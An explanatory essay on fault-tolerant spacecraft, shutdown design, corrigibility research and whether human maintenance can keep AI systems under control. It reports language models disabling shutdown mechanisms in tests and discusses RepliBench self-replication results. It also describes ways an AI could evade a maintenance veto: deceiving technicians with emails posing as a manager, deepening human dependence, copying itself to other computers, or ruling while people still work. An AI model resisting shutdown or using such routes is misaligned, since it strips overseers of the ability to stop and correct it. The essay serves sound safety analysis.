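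The ambiguity also affects ground controllers, because a spacecraft that is protecting itself can look broken from Earth. On 16 October 2024 they told Voyager 1 to turn on a heater, and two days later they found that it hadn't responded. Space.com's *Voyager 1 spacecraft phones home* explains that the command had triggered the spacecraft's protection against using too much power. It had switched off its main transmitter and turned to a weaker one last used in 1981.

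### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

Voyager's program could only try a fixed series of switches. In May 1999 NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL used Deep Space 1 to test Remote Agent, software that worked out its own repairs. The operators gave it goals, such as photographing certain asteroids and running the engine for a certain time. A planner turned the goals into a schedule, and an executive program carried it out by sending commands to the equipment.

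A third program, called Livingstone, diagnosed faults. It had a model of how each component behaves when it works and when it fails in various ways, and it looked for a combination of these states that fitted the commands and sensor readings. Suppose the executive turns on a camera and the sensor on the camera's switch still reads "off", but the camera is drawing current. A broken sensor would explain both readings, while a broken switch wouldn't explain the current.

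The experiment began on Monday 17 May. Remote Agent first dealt with a simulated fault in which the camera seemed stuck on, by making a new plan that allowed for the camera's power use. It then started the spacecraft's ion engine. At about seven o'clock on Tuesday morning, the engine was still running, although Remote Agent should already have shut it down.

Two parts of the executive were each waiting for the other to act. One piece of code lacked a safeguard against this, and the result depended on which part ran first. The executive could still take direct commands from the ground, so the team used them to gather information and then stopped the experiment. By late afternoon they had found the mistake.

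JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) gives Remote Agent much of the credit for this diagnosis, saying that it had provided all the clues. According to Bernard and colleagues, people worked out what had gone wrong from records the software had sent down of the messages between its parts. Livingstone had models of the spacecraft's equipment, but these didn't help it find a mistake in the executive.

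The software had run about 3,000 times on Earth without this fault appearing. By the statistical rule that applied to coverage, this supports only the claim that the fault occurs less than about once in 1,000 runs, and only if flight conditions resemble those on the ground.

The team soon wrote a correction, but the managers of Deep Space 1 decided not to send it, because nobody had tested it enough. They considered the fault unlikely to recur in a short test, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did. On Friday 21 May Remote Agent ran for another six hours and handled three more simulated faults. It reactivated an electronics unit that had stopped responding, and it recognised that a sensor, rather than the device it monitored, had failed. Rayman (1999), in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*, compared these two problems to a warning light in a car, which can mean that either the engine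 or the light is faulty. When a thruster seemed stuck closed, Remote Agent switched to a way of controlling the spacecraft without it.

During the same test, a message about the engine's state went missing, so Remote Agent had a wrong estimate of that state and sent the engine no further commands. The team counted all its objectives as met over the two runs. Remote Agent's models covered the simulated faults, but both unplanned problems arose in software.

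Remote Agent also shows how pursuing a goal can undo a human decision. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a goal to keep a device on for a set period. If the executive found the device off during that period, it would do whatever was necessary to turn it back on, even if a person had switched it off by a separate route. To keep the device off, the operators had to change the goal itself, which Remote Agent allowed them to do from the ground.

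### How engineers repaired Voyager 1 in 2024

Engineers designed every step of Voyager 1's repair. In November 2023 the spacecraft began sending a repeating pattern of 1s and 0s instead of its data. The fault was in the computer that prepares data for transmission. The team tried to restart the computer, but NASA reported that this didn't help. Each command took 22.5 hours to reach the spacecraft, and the engineers had to consult decades-old documents to work out what a new command would do.

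In March 2024 one of the engineers' commands made the computer send back a copy of its entire memory. They compared it with an earlier copy, found that about 3 per cent of the memory was corrupt, and traced this to a single failed chip. They couldn't replace the chip, and no other part of the memory had room for all the code it had held, so they divided the code into pieces, stored them in different places and corrected every reference from one piece to another.

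They moved the code for engineering data first, and on 20 April they received readable reports on the spacecraft's condition for the first time in five months. All four working instruments were returning data again by June. An earlier repair on Voyager 2 was much simpler, since engineers only had to reset one flipped bit, according to JPL's *Engineers Diagnosing Voyager 2 Data System Update* (2010).

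STAR could have replaced a failed memory unit by itself if it had a spare and a good copy of the contents. Voyager 1's program had to be rearranged, and someone had to judge whether the result would still do the same job. This kept people in control of the repair, but it meant five months without usable data. A machine that could not wait that long would need a faster method, since even five minutes might be too long during an orbit insertion, for example.

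### Designing a stop that lasts

The simplest way to remove the ambiguity is to give a stop command a form that a fault is unlikely to produce. Random noise would match a particular code of 64 binary digits about once in 18 billion billion attempts. Sending the extra digits at Voyager's command rate of 16 per second takes four seconds. To keep out forgeries as well, the code has to depend on a secret key and a counter, which prevents a recording of an old command from working again.

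If stop commands require authentication, people who lose the key can no longer stop the machine, and neither can a bystander who sees it doing harm. A designer can reduce this problem by letting anyone stop the machine but requiring a key to restart it. This suits a factory robot better than a spacecraft, because if anyone could stop a spacecraft, a stranger with a transmitter could end its mission.

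A power cut can't include a code that marks it as deliberate. An operator who wants a machine to stay off therefore has to record that decision in memory that survives without power. Every restart routine has to check this record first, so that the stop takes priority over recovery.

A shutdown order has to apply to the machine's monitor as well as to its working units. Avizienis and colleagues designed STAR's monitor to treat a missing message from a unit as a fault. If someone had switched off only a processor, the monitor would have replaced it with a spare.

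A stop with this much authority is dangerous if it happens by accident. Suppose a stop circuit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering falsely during a mission and a 1 in 100 chance of failing when someone needs it. The table shows what happens if a designer uses two or three such circuits that fail independently.

| Circuits needed to stop the machine | Chance of a false stop | Chance that a real stop fails |
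|---|---|---|
| The only circuit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Either of two | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both of two | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Any two of three | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 10,000 |

Two circuits improve one figure and worsen the other, while a vote among three improves both. As with other kinds of voting, the result would be unreliable if the circuits failed from a shared cause. Three circuits also need more equipment and testing.

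A limit on retries stops a machine from restarting over and over while people try to shut it down. It also gives modest protection when no one has sent a proper stop command. The machine must keep its count of attempts through a restart, or the count will begin again from zero each time. With a limit, the machine will sometimes stop trying too early. If a passing disturbance makes each attempt fail half the time, a machine with Voyager's limit of four will stop trying in about 6 per cent of cases. The designer must also decide whether a machine that has run out of retries shuts down or, like Voyager, carries on with a stored plan.

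People can correct a mistaken repair only if they know about it, so the machine should keep a log of what it changed and why. Logs take up memory and transmission time. At Voyager's usual rate of 160 bits per second, a page of 2,000 characters takes 100 seconds to send. An incomplete log can mislead. During Remote Agent's flight, one display made no allowance for missing records and led to wrong conclusions about how far the plan had got. The repair routine shouldn't be able to edit the log, because a faulty routine could then erase the evidence of its mistakes.

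If a self-repairing machine can alter its stop circuit and the program that checks commands, a mistaken repair might disable them. Preventing it from altering them adds them to the hard core of parts that the machine can't repair. Putting them in permanently fixed memory would keep people from repairing them too, and Voyager 1 recovered in 2024 only because engineers could still rewrite its program. A compromise is to allow changes only with an authenticated command from people, which makes repair as slow as it was on Voyager.

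All these rules need an exception for orbit insertions and other operations that are more dangerous to interrupt than to finish. The machine can postpone a stop until the operation is over, but the operators should set a time limit on the delay beforehand. If the machine could extend the limit itself, it could postpone the stop indefinitely.

### Restarting by rule and resisting in order to finish

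Tiago Nogueira, who helped operate Gaia, said while explaining its retirement that "spacecraft really don't want to be switched off". This is a fair figure of speech, but Gaia's restart routine had no connection with its purpose of mapping stars. It would have rebooted the spacecraft even if the mapping were finished.

By contrast, a system that resisted a stop in order to finish a task would look for another way to restart if the usual one didn't work, and it would have no reason to resist once the task was complete. Changing the task and blocking the usual route are reasonable ways to tell the two kinds of system apart. Remote Agent lies somewhere between them. It found new ways to reach its goals when spacecraft equipment failed, but it didn't plan around its operators.

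Steve Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced systems with goals will tend to protect themselves unless their designers counteract the tendency. His argument, as it applies to being switched off, needs roughly these premises:

1. The system chooses its actions by predicting how well they will serve some goal.
2. It will achieve less of that goal if someone switches it off.
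3. It knows that this might happen and can do something to prevent it.
4. Preventing it costs less, in terms of the goal, than it gains.
5. Nothing else in its goal or its design outweighs the difference.

Suppose that finishing the task is worth V to the system and being switched off is worth nothing. If it can reduce the probability of being switched off from p to p′ at a cost of k, it does better by resisting whenever

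(p − p′)V > k.

With V = 100, lowering the risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent is worth 4, so the system would resist whenever doing so loses less value than that. The calculation doesn't require fear or a wish to live. This partly answers an objection from the AI researchers Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, who argued in 2019 that a drive for survival comes from evolution and that machines have no such history. A machine without that drive could still calculate that it can't finish its work while switched off.

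The first premise is doubtful, though, for systems that follow learned habits and don't consistently pursue one goal. The second depends on the goal. A system told to run until noon or until someone stops it loses nothing by stopping, while one that must produce as much as possible always loses something. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved that in certain simplified environments, avoiding shutdown is the best policy for most possible goals. But engineers don't pick goals at random, and a trained system needn't follow the best policy for any goal.

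In tests in 2025 and 2026, researchers announced a shutdown while language models were in the middle of a task, and some models disabled the shutdown mechanism in some runs. Some people take this as early evidence for Omohundro's argument. Others think the models had received conflicting instructions and prioritized the instruction to finish the task.

The fifth premise allows for a technical solution in which designers give the system a goal that makes it accept being stopped, but this is difficult. *Corrigibility* (Nate Soares and colleagues, 2015) considers a system with a shutdown button that has one goal until someone presses the button and then a second goal, to shut down. If the system would score 100 by working and 10 by shutting down, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If shutting down would score 200, it has a reason to get the button pressed.

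One remedy is to make the two scores equal by adding 90 to the score for shutting down in the first case. The system then gains nothing by influencing whether the button is pressed. But it also has no reason to keep the button working, or to give buttons to any machines it builds. A self-repairing machine with this design might repair everything except its own stop circuit, if repairing that circuit used up resources. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements, and they left the problem open.

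*The Off-Switch Game* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) takes another approach. In its model, a robot wants to do what is good for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, proposing the action is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person allows the good action and prevents the bad one. The robot therefore does best by letting the person decide whether to switch it off.

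This depends on the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is sure the action is good gains nothing by asking. It also depends on the person's judgement. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e = 6 − 10e.

At an error rate above 40 per cent, this is less than 2 and the robot does better to act without asking. In practice, the robot has to rely on its estimate of the error rate, which may be wrong. Ryan Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that the result can also fail if the programmers make a mistake in the robot's initial beliefs about what people value. The robot might then rule out the true answer from the start, become confident in a wrong one and ignore an order to stop. Carey concluded that a robot should have a reason to obey a shutdown command that doesn't depend on its other beliefs being correct.

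## Whether dependence on human maintenance keeps machines under control

A machine that ignores every order to stop will still wear out, so if only people can repair it, they can eventually stop it by not repairing it. The early writers who thought about machines and the people who tend them did not rely on this safeguard, even though it seems to be one that no programming mistake can remove.

### Butler, Forster and Turing

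In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. He argued, half seriously, that machines were evolving much faster than animals and would one day rule the world. He expected that even then people would feed the machines, repair them and help to produce new ones. Butler thought machines would depend on people for the survival of their kind until they could reproduce by themselves, which he considered a remote prospect.

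Butler did not expect machines' dependence on human maintenance to keep people in charge. He compared people's future position to that of horses and dogs, whose owners treat them well because they are useful. People also depended on machines, so neither could easily do without the other. Butler called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun.

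Samuel Butler reworked his article "Darwin among the Machines" in 1865 and returned to its theme in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has destroyed most of its machinery. To the objection that machines can't reproduce without human help, a philosopher in the novel answers that red clover can't reproduce without bumblebees, yet nobody denies that it has a reproductive system. To the objection that machines are only servants, he replies that "man must suffer terribly on ceasing to benefit the machines". He claims that people who lost every tool, and the knowledge of how to make more, would die out within six weeks.

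E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) describes people who have lost that knowledge. They live underground in separate rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food and music. People still help run it, but each knows only a small part, and nobody understands the whole. When the music develops gasping sounds, listeners complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, then get used to the noise. After beds stop appearing all over the world, the committee finally admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. The Machine never rebels, but people die when it fails because they can neither mend it nor live without it.

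Alan Turing expected computers to take over their own maintenance. In his *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, he told the London Mathematical Society that his planned computer, the ACE, would be staffed by "masters", who would write its programs, and "servants", who would feed it punched cards, collect data and repair faulty parts. In time, mechanical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants, and the computer would also take over any programming that had become routine. Turing thought the masters might protect their jobs by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish", but he did not suggest that the servants might resist.

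*The Essential Turing* (2004), a collection of Turing's papers, also contains a talk from about 1951 in which a mechanic looks after a machine that learns. If the mechanic suspects a malfunction, he can return the machine to an earlier state and ask its teacher to repeat the lessons, which gives him some influence over what the machine becomes. But later in the talk Turing said that such machines would not die, would soon surpass human intelligence and would at some stage take control, as in *Erewhon*. He didn't explain what would happen to the mechanic. In a 1951 radio talk, he mentioned a faster way to keep machines subservient, which was to turn off the power "at strategic moments".

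### The argument for a maintenance veto

The case for relying on maintenance can be put in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every machine needs repairs to keep working.
2. Only people can make those repairs.
3. People can refuse to make them.
4. People can therefore stop any machine by refusing.

It is hard to dispute that machines depend on human maintenance, and they need more than repairs. *From Idea to Reality* notes that von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine did not deal with fuel or energy. A real machine that repaired itself perfectly would still stop if nobody kept its power station running.

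Self-repair weakens the second premise gradually. A computer like STAR could work for years on its spares before it needed human maintenance, and a factory with complete closure would never need it. Each improvement in self-repair lengthens the time between people refusing to maintain a machine and the machine failing.

The third premise is true in the sense that nobody can force a machine's maintainers to work if they are all determined not to. But refusal is a useful safeguard only if its consequences are bearable, enough people refuse together, they know when to refuse, and the refusal takes effect in time.

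### What refusing would cost

Butler's point about mutual dependence is a serious objection to the third premise. If a city's computers run its water and electricity supplies, the city loses these services as the computers wear out. The disruption grows slowly at first, because most of the computers continue to work.

When a city withholds maintenance from computers it depends on, the harm to the city grows much faster if the computers, or whoever controls them, respond by stopping their services at once. The outcome then depends on which side can hold out longer. Suppose the city can manage for 30 days without the computers, and they can run for 200 days without maintenance. The city has to give in first, even though the computers would eventually fail.

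People can improve their position by keeping pumps and switches they can operate by hand, or by dividing the work among independent systems. If ten systems each supply a tenth of a service, people can stop maintaining one and lose only that tenth. As with redundant hardware, this works only if the other nine don't fail or stop for the same reason.

### How long an unserviced cluster would last

Suppose the technicians at an AI data centre stop work but it still receives electricity, water and network connections. Meta's figures for its Llama 3 training run work out at about one hardware fault for every 64,000 GPU hours. If each fault permanently removes one GPU and the rate λ stays constant, half the GPUs will be gone after

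0.693/λ = 0.693 × 64,000 hours,

or about five years.

The result depends heavily on what a fault does. GPUs often come eight to a server, and one broken part may disable the whole server if nobody can open it. But some faults disappear after a restart. The table shows how these assumptions change the estimate.

| Effect of a hardware fault | Time until half the GPUs are gone |
|---|---|
| Removes one GPU | 5 years |
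| Removes a server with eight GPUs | 230 days |
| Removes a server, but a restart clears nine faults in ten | 6 years |

A robot that could move good parts from broken servers into working ones would bring the second case closer to the first. Butler expected people to do something similar, "working up their corpses into new machines". Starting with twice as many servers, if the extra ones run and age with the rest, delays the decline only by the time it takes for half the servers to fail, which is 230 days in the second case.

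Losing half the cluster wouldn't necessarily stop the AI system either. Running a trained model takes far less hardware than training it. If the model can run on 16 servers, a cluster that starts with 2,048 can halve seven times and still run it. Even in the fastest case in the table, seven halvings take more than four years.

These estimates extrapolate from 54 days of Meta's data to several years. Fans and pumps wear out with age, so the failure rate would probably rise. A single failure in the cooling system could also stop every server at once. But a Microsoft experiment suggests that sealed machines can last well without maintenance. In 2018 the company sank a container with 855 servers off Orkney in Scotland, and only six had failed when it raised the container two years later. In a comparison group on land, eight of 135 failed. Microsoft's engineers thought that the container's nitrogen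 atmosphere helped, and that it also helped to have no people inside jostling the parts. These servers did not do the same work as GPUs in a large training run, and people on shore still supplied their power.

People could stop machines much faster by cutting off their electricity than by refusing to repair them. Backup generators typically have enough fuel for a few days, so a data centre without its own power station would stop soon after the grid failed or someone disconnected it. If everyone stopped work, not just the technicians, the power would probably fail long before the GPUs wore out.

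### Finding other maintainers

If some technicians refuse to work, others may take their place. Suppose a data centre needs 20 technicians and 1,000 people in the region have the right skills. The refusal fails if 20 of them accept the work, so at least 981 have to refuse. An AI system with access to money could offer high wages, and it could email the technicians instructions that appeared to come from a human manager. It might also persuade people openly that it deserved their help.

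Refusal is easier to organise when only a few suppliers can provide something. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The company or its government could stop supplying and servicing these machines without needing thousands of technicians to agree. But because very few people would make that decision, an AI system would have fewer people to persuade.

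Governments have already tried withholding maintenance from one another's industries. In October 2022 the United States restricted American support for advanced chip production in China. The Wall Street Journal reported that two American equipment makers, KLA and Lam Research, withdrew staff from the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC and paused support for machines already installed there. This gave YMTC a strong reason to end its dependence, and it continued to make chips while turning increasingly to Chinese equipment. However, YMTC had its own engineers and other Chinese firms to turn to, which an AI system without human allies would lack.

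### Losing the skill to step in

People who no longer do a job may be unable to take it back. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined this problem in industrial plants where an operator watches an automatic system and takes over when it fails. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who only watches for long enough loses this skill. But operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

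Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but in an emergency they have no time to do this. Operators of early automated plants had the advantage of having once run the process by hand. Bainbridge reported some concern that later generations would not have these skills.

A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish clinics. Before the clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, the rate in examinations done without AI fell to 22.4 per cent. The fall is consistent with doctors losing skill, but the study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of it.

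People who lose the skills to do a machine's work can still veto its operation by refusing to repair it, but the veto then does them more harm. If they can't run the water supply by hand, for example, they could lose their water when its computers fail.

Automation also makes it harder for technicians to know when to refuse maintenance. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. An automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. And if a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, nobody can check every decision in real time. Technicians could therefore keep servicing a machine for years after they should have stopped.

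Bainbridge suggested that operators should run the process by hand briefly each shift or, if this is impractical, practise on simulators. Simulators can teach general strategies, but they can't reproduce faults nobody has foreseen. Operators of the most successful automatic systems may need the most training, because they get so little practice. Managers may find it hard to justify spending so much on skills that operators almost never use.

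### Slow and costly vetoes

A defender of the maintenance argument can accept these objections and reply that people who can withhold maintenance still have a veto, even if it works slowly or harms them too. Employers take strikes seriously even though strikers lose wages.

Refusing to maintain a machine prevents the harm people fear only if the machine loses the ability to do that harm before it has had time to do it or find other maintainers. If a cluster can run for four years without technicians, their refusal could stop it from carrying out a plan that takes decades, but not from launching a cyberattack that takes an afternoon.

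The threat of refusal may also influence a system before anyone refuses. An AI system with long-term goals would have a reason not to provoke the people it relied on. It would also have a reason to look for other maintainers and to make people more dependent on it, so that refusing would harm them more. A system that expected to finish its task next week would have little reason to protect its access to repairs.

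Machines' dependence on human maintenance does more to protect people's lives than to keep people in control. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, points out that AI systems would destroy themselves if they killed everyone before they could survive alone. Cotra also thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while people still did essential physical work. Human history has many parallels, such as medieval lords, who ruled the peasants they depended on for food. The protection against extinction also assumes that the AI systems understand what they depend on and want to survive.

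### Who maintains the machines now

People still do most of the physical work of keeping AI running. The US Census Bureau counted about 501,000 data centre jobs in 2023, up from 306,000 in 2016, although these include office and software jobs. Recovery software can work around a faulty server, but a technician generally has to replace the broken part.

Robots in data centres mostly do narrow jobs. Mechanical arms have fetched tape cartridges in storage libraries since the 1980s. Novva, a data-centre company in Utah, has used four-legged robots to patrol its buildings and take temperature readings. In 2024 Microsoft researchers described prototypes for handling and cleaning the optical connectors in a data centre's network. These machines could reduce the number of technicians needed, but none comes close to doing a technician's whole job.

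Chip factories are more automated. Vehicles on overhead rails carry sealed boxes of silicon wafers between machines, and software schedules the work. Yet TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has more than 80,000 employees. Engineers still maintain and adjust the machines, and the factories depend on suppliers of ultrapure chemicals, gases and replacement parts.

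So the second premise of the maintenance argument is still true, but companies have commercial reasons to change that. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own operations as soon as the technology allows, because production would be faster and cheaper. In that case, people would voluntarily give up the veto gradually, as each job was automated.

### Copying to other computers

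An AI system might escape one group of maintainers by copying itself to computers that other people look after. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published RepliBench, a set of evaluations of this ability. The evaluations cover obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of its developer's systems, installing the copy elsewhere and keeping it running.

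In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this fell to nine groups. The models could rent computers from cloud companies and write programs that spread themselves, but they had difficulty passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own but were improving quickly. In December 2025 it reported that success rates on its replication evaluations had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

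These figures should be read with caution because RepliBench tests the steps separately, and some tasks use simulated services. A system with a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. Given ten attempts at the whole sequence, it would have about a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, unless an early failure alerted someone. The evaluations also test whether a model can replicate when asked, so they don't show whether it would try to on its own. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the limits of newer ones.

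Replication doesn't remove an AI system's need for maintenance, because each copy runs on a computer that people power, cool and repair. A system that spread could survive any one company's refusal to maintain its computers, and people would find it harder to stop every copy without shutting down computers they need. But if everyone stopped maintaining data centres, the copies would fail along with the original.

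### When AI could do without people

Cotra calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if the systems, with the factories, power stations and robots that support them, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died. This is a much harder test than RepliBench, because the systems would have to mine quartz, manufacture chips, repair the robots that did this work, and find substitutes when materials ran short. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

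Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks it will take much longer. In a debate with Cotra, he gave a median estimate of 50 years, less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Much of their disagreement in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* concerns robots. Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots aren't yet very useful. Cotra thinks this is mainly because their software isn't good enough, which better AI could fix. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate. Human hands can feel and adjust their grip in ways robots can't match, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot may soon need repair.

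Lee and Cotra also disagree about whether the growth in robot numbers has begun. If factories make 10,000 useful robots in the first year and double production every year, they will have made about 10 million after ten years, 100 million after 13 and a billion after 17. This fits Lee's estimate that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. It also fits Cotra's forecast if today's robots are good enough for that growth to have begun and about 10 million robots are enough. Lee especially doubts that today's robots are good enough.

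Robots without human maintenance would also have to spend time repairing one another. If a robot works for M hours between breakdowns and each repair takes w hours of robot labour, the fleet spends a share w/M of its working time on repairs. If each robot breaks down after 168 hours of work and needs 20 hours of repair, that share is about 12 per cent, which a large fleet could spare. If a repair took 168 hours, the robots would do nothing but repair one another. For a self-sufficient fleet, w would also have to include the work of making the spare parts, starting with mining the raw materials, so it would be much larger than the time it takes to fit them.

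Lee pointed out, much as von Neumann had, that living tissue, unlike manufactured parts, can heal itself. He thought matching the human body might take a different kind of technology. Cotra suggested that very capable AI systems might develop such a technology, perhaps tiny machines that copy themselves, and so might never need a large population of humanoid robots. Lee did not rule this out but thought it could take decades.

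Lee also argued that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because much of what the workers know isn't written down. TSMC's experience in Arizona gives this some support. In 2023 the company delayed its first factory there because it lacked workers with the skills to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. Cotra replied that companies would train AI systems on this work because it would be profitable, and that sufficiently capable systems could learn the rest by experiment. Clara Collier, the debate's moderator, objected that the many suppliers further back in the chain have less incentive to automate. Cotra expected general-purpose robots to deal with this.

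Cotra and Lee both think AI could run most things well before it can do without people. Cotra described a society in which AI systems direct unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces, and suggested that a few thousand people might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thought it would take tens of millions, because small jobs that robots can't do are scattered across the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of the work, that person has to be in Chile. He thought such a society might be possible a decade or more before AI became fully self-sufficient, but hoped that the workers wouldn't put up with it. Whether they could refuse would depend on what else they had to live on.

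Cotra also expects a period in which nobody can tell whether AI is self-sufficient, because people will still do some of the work and it won't be clear how hard they would be to replace. Sending the maintainers away for a month would reveal the jobs that need doing every day but not slow wear, because a cluster that loses half its GPUs in five years loses only about 1 per cent in a month.
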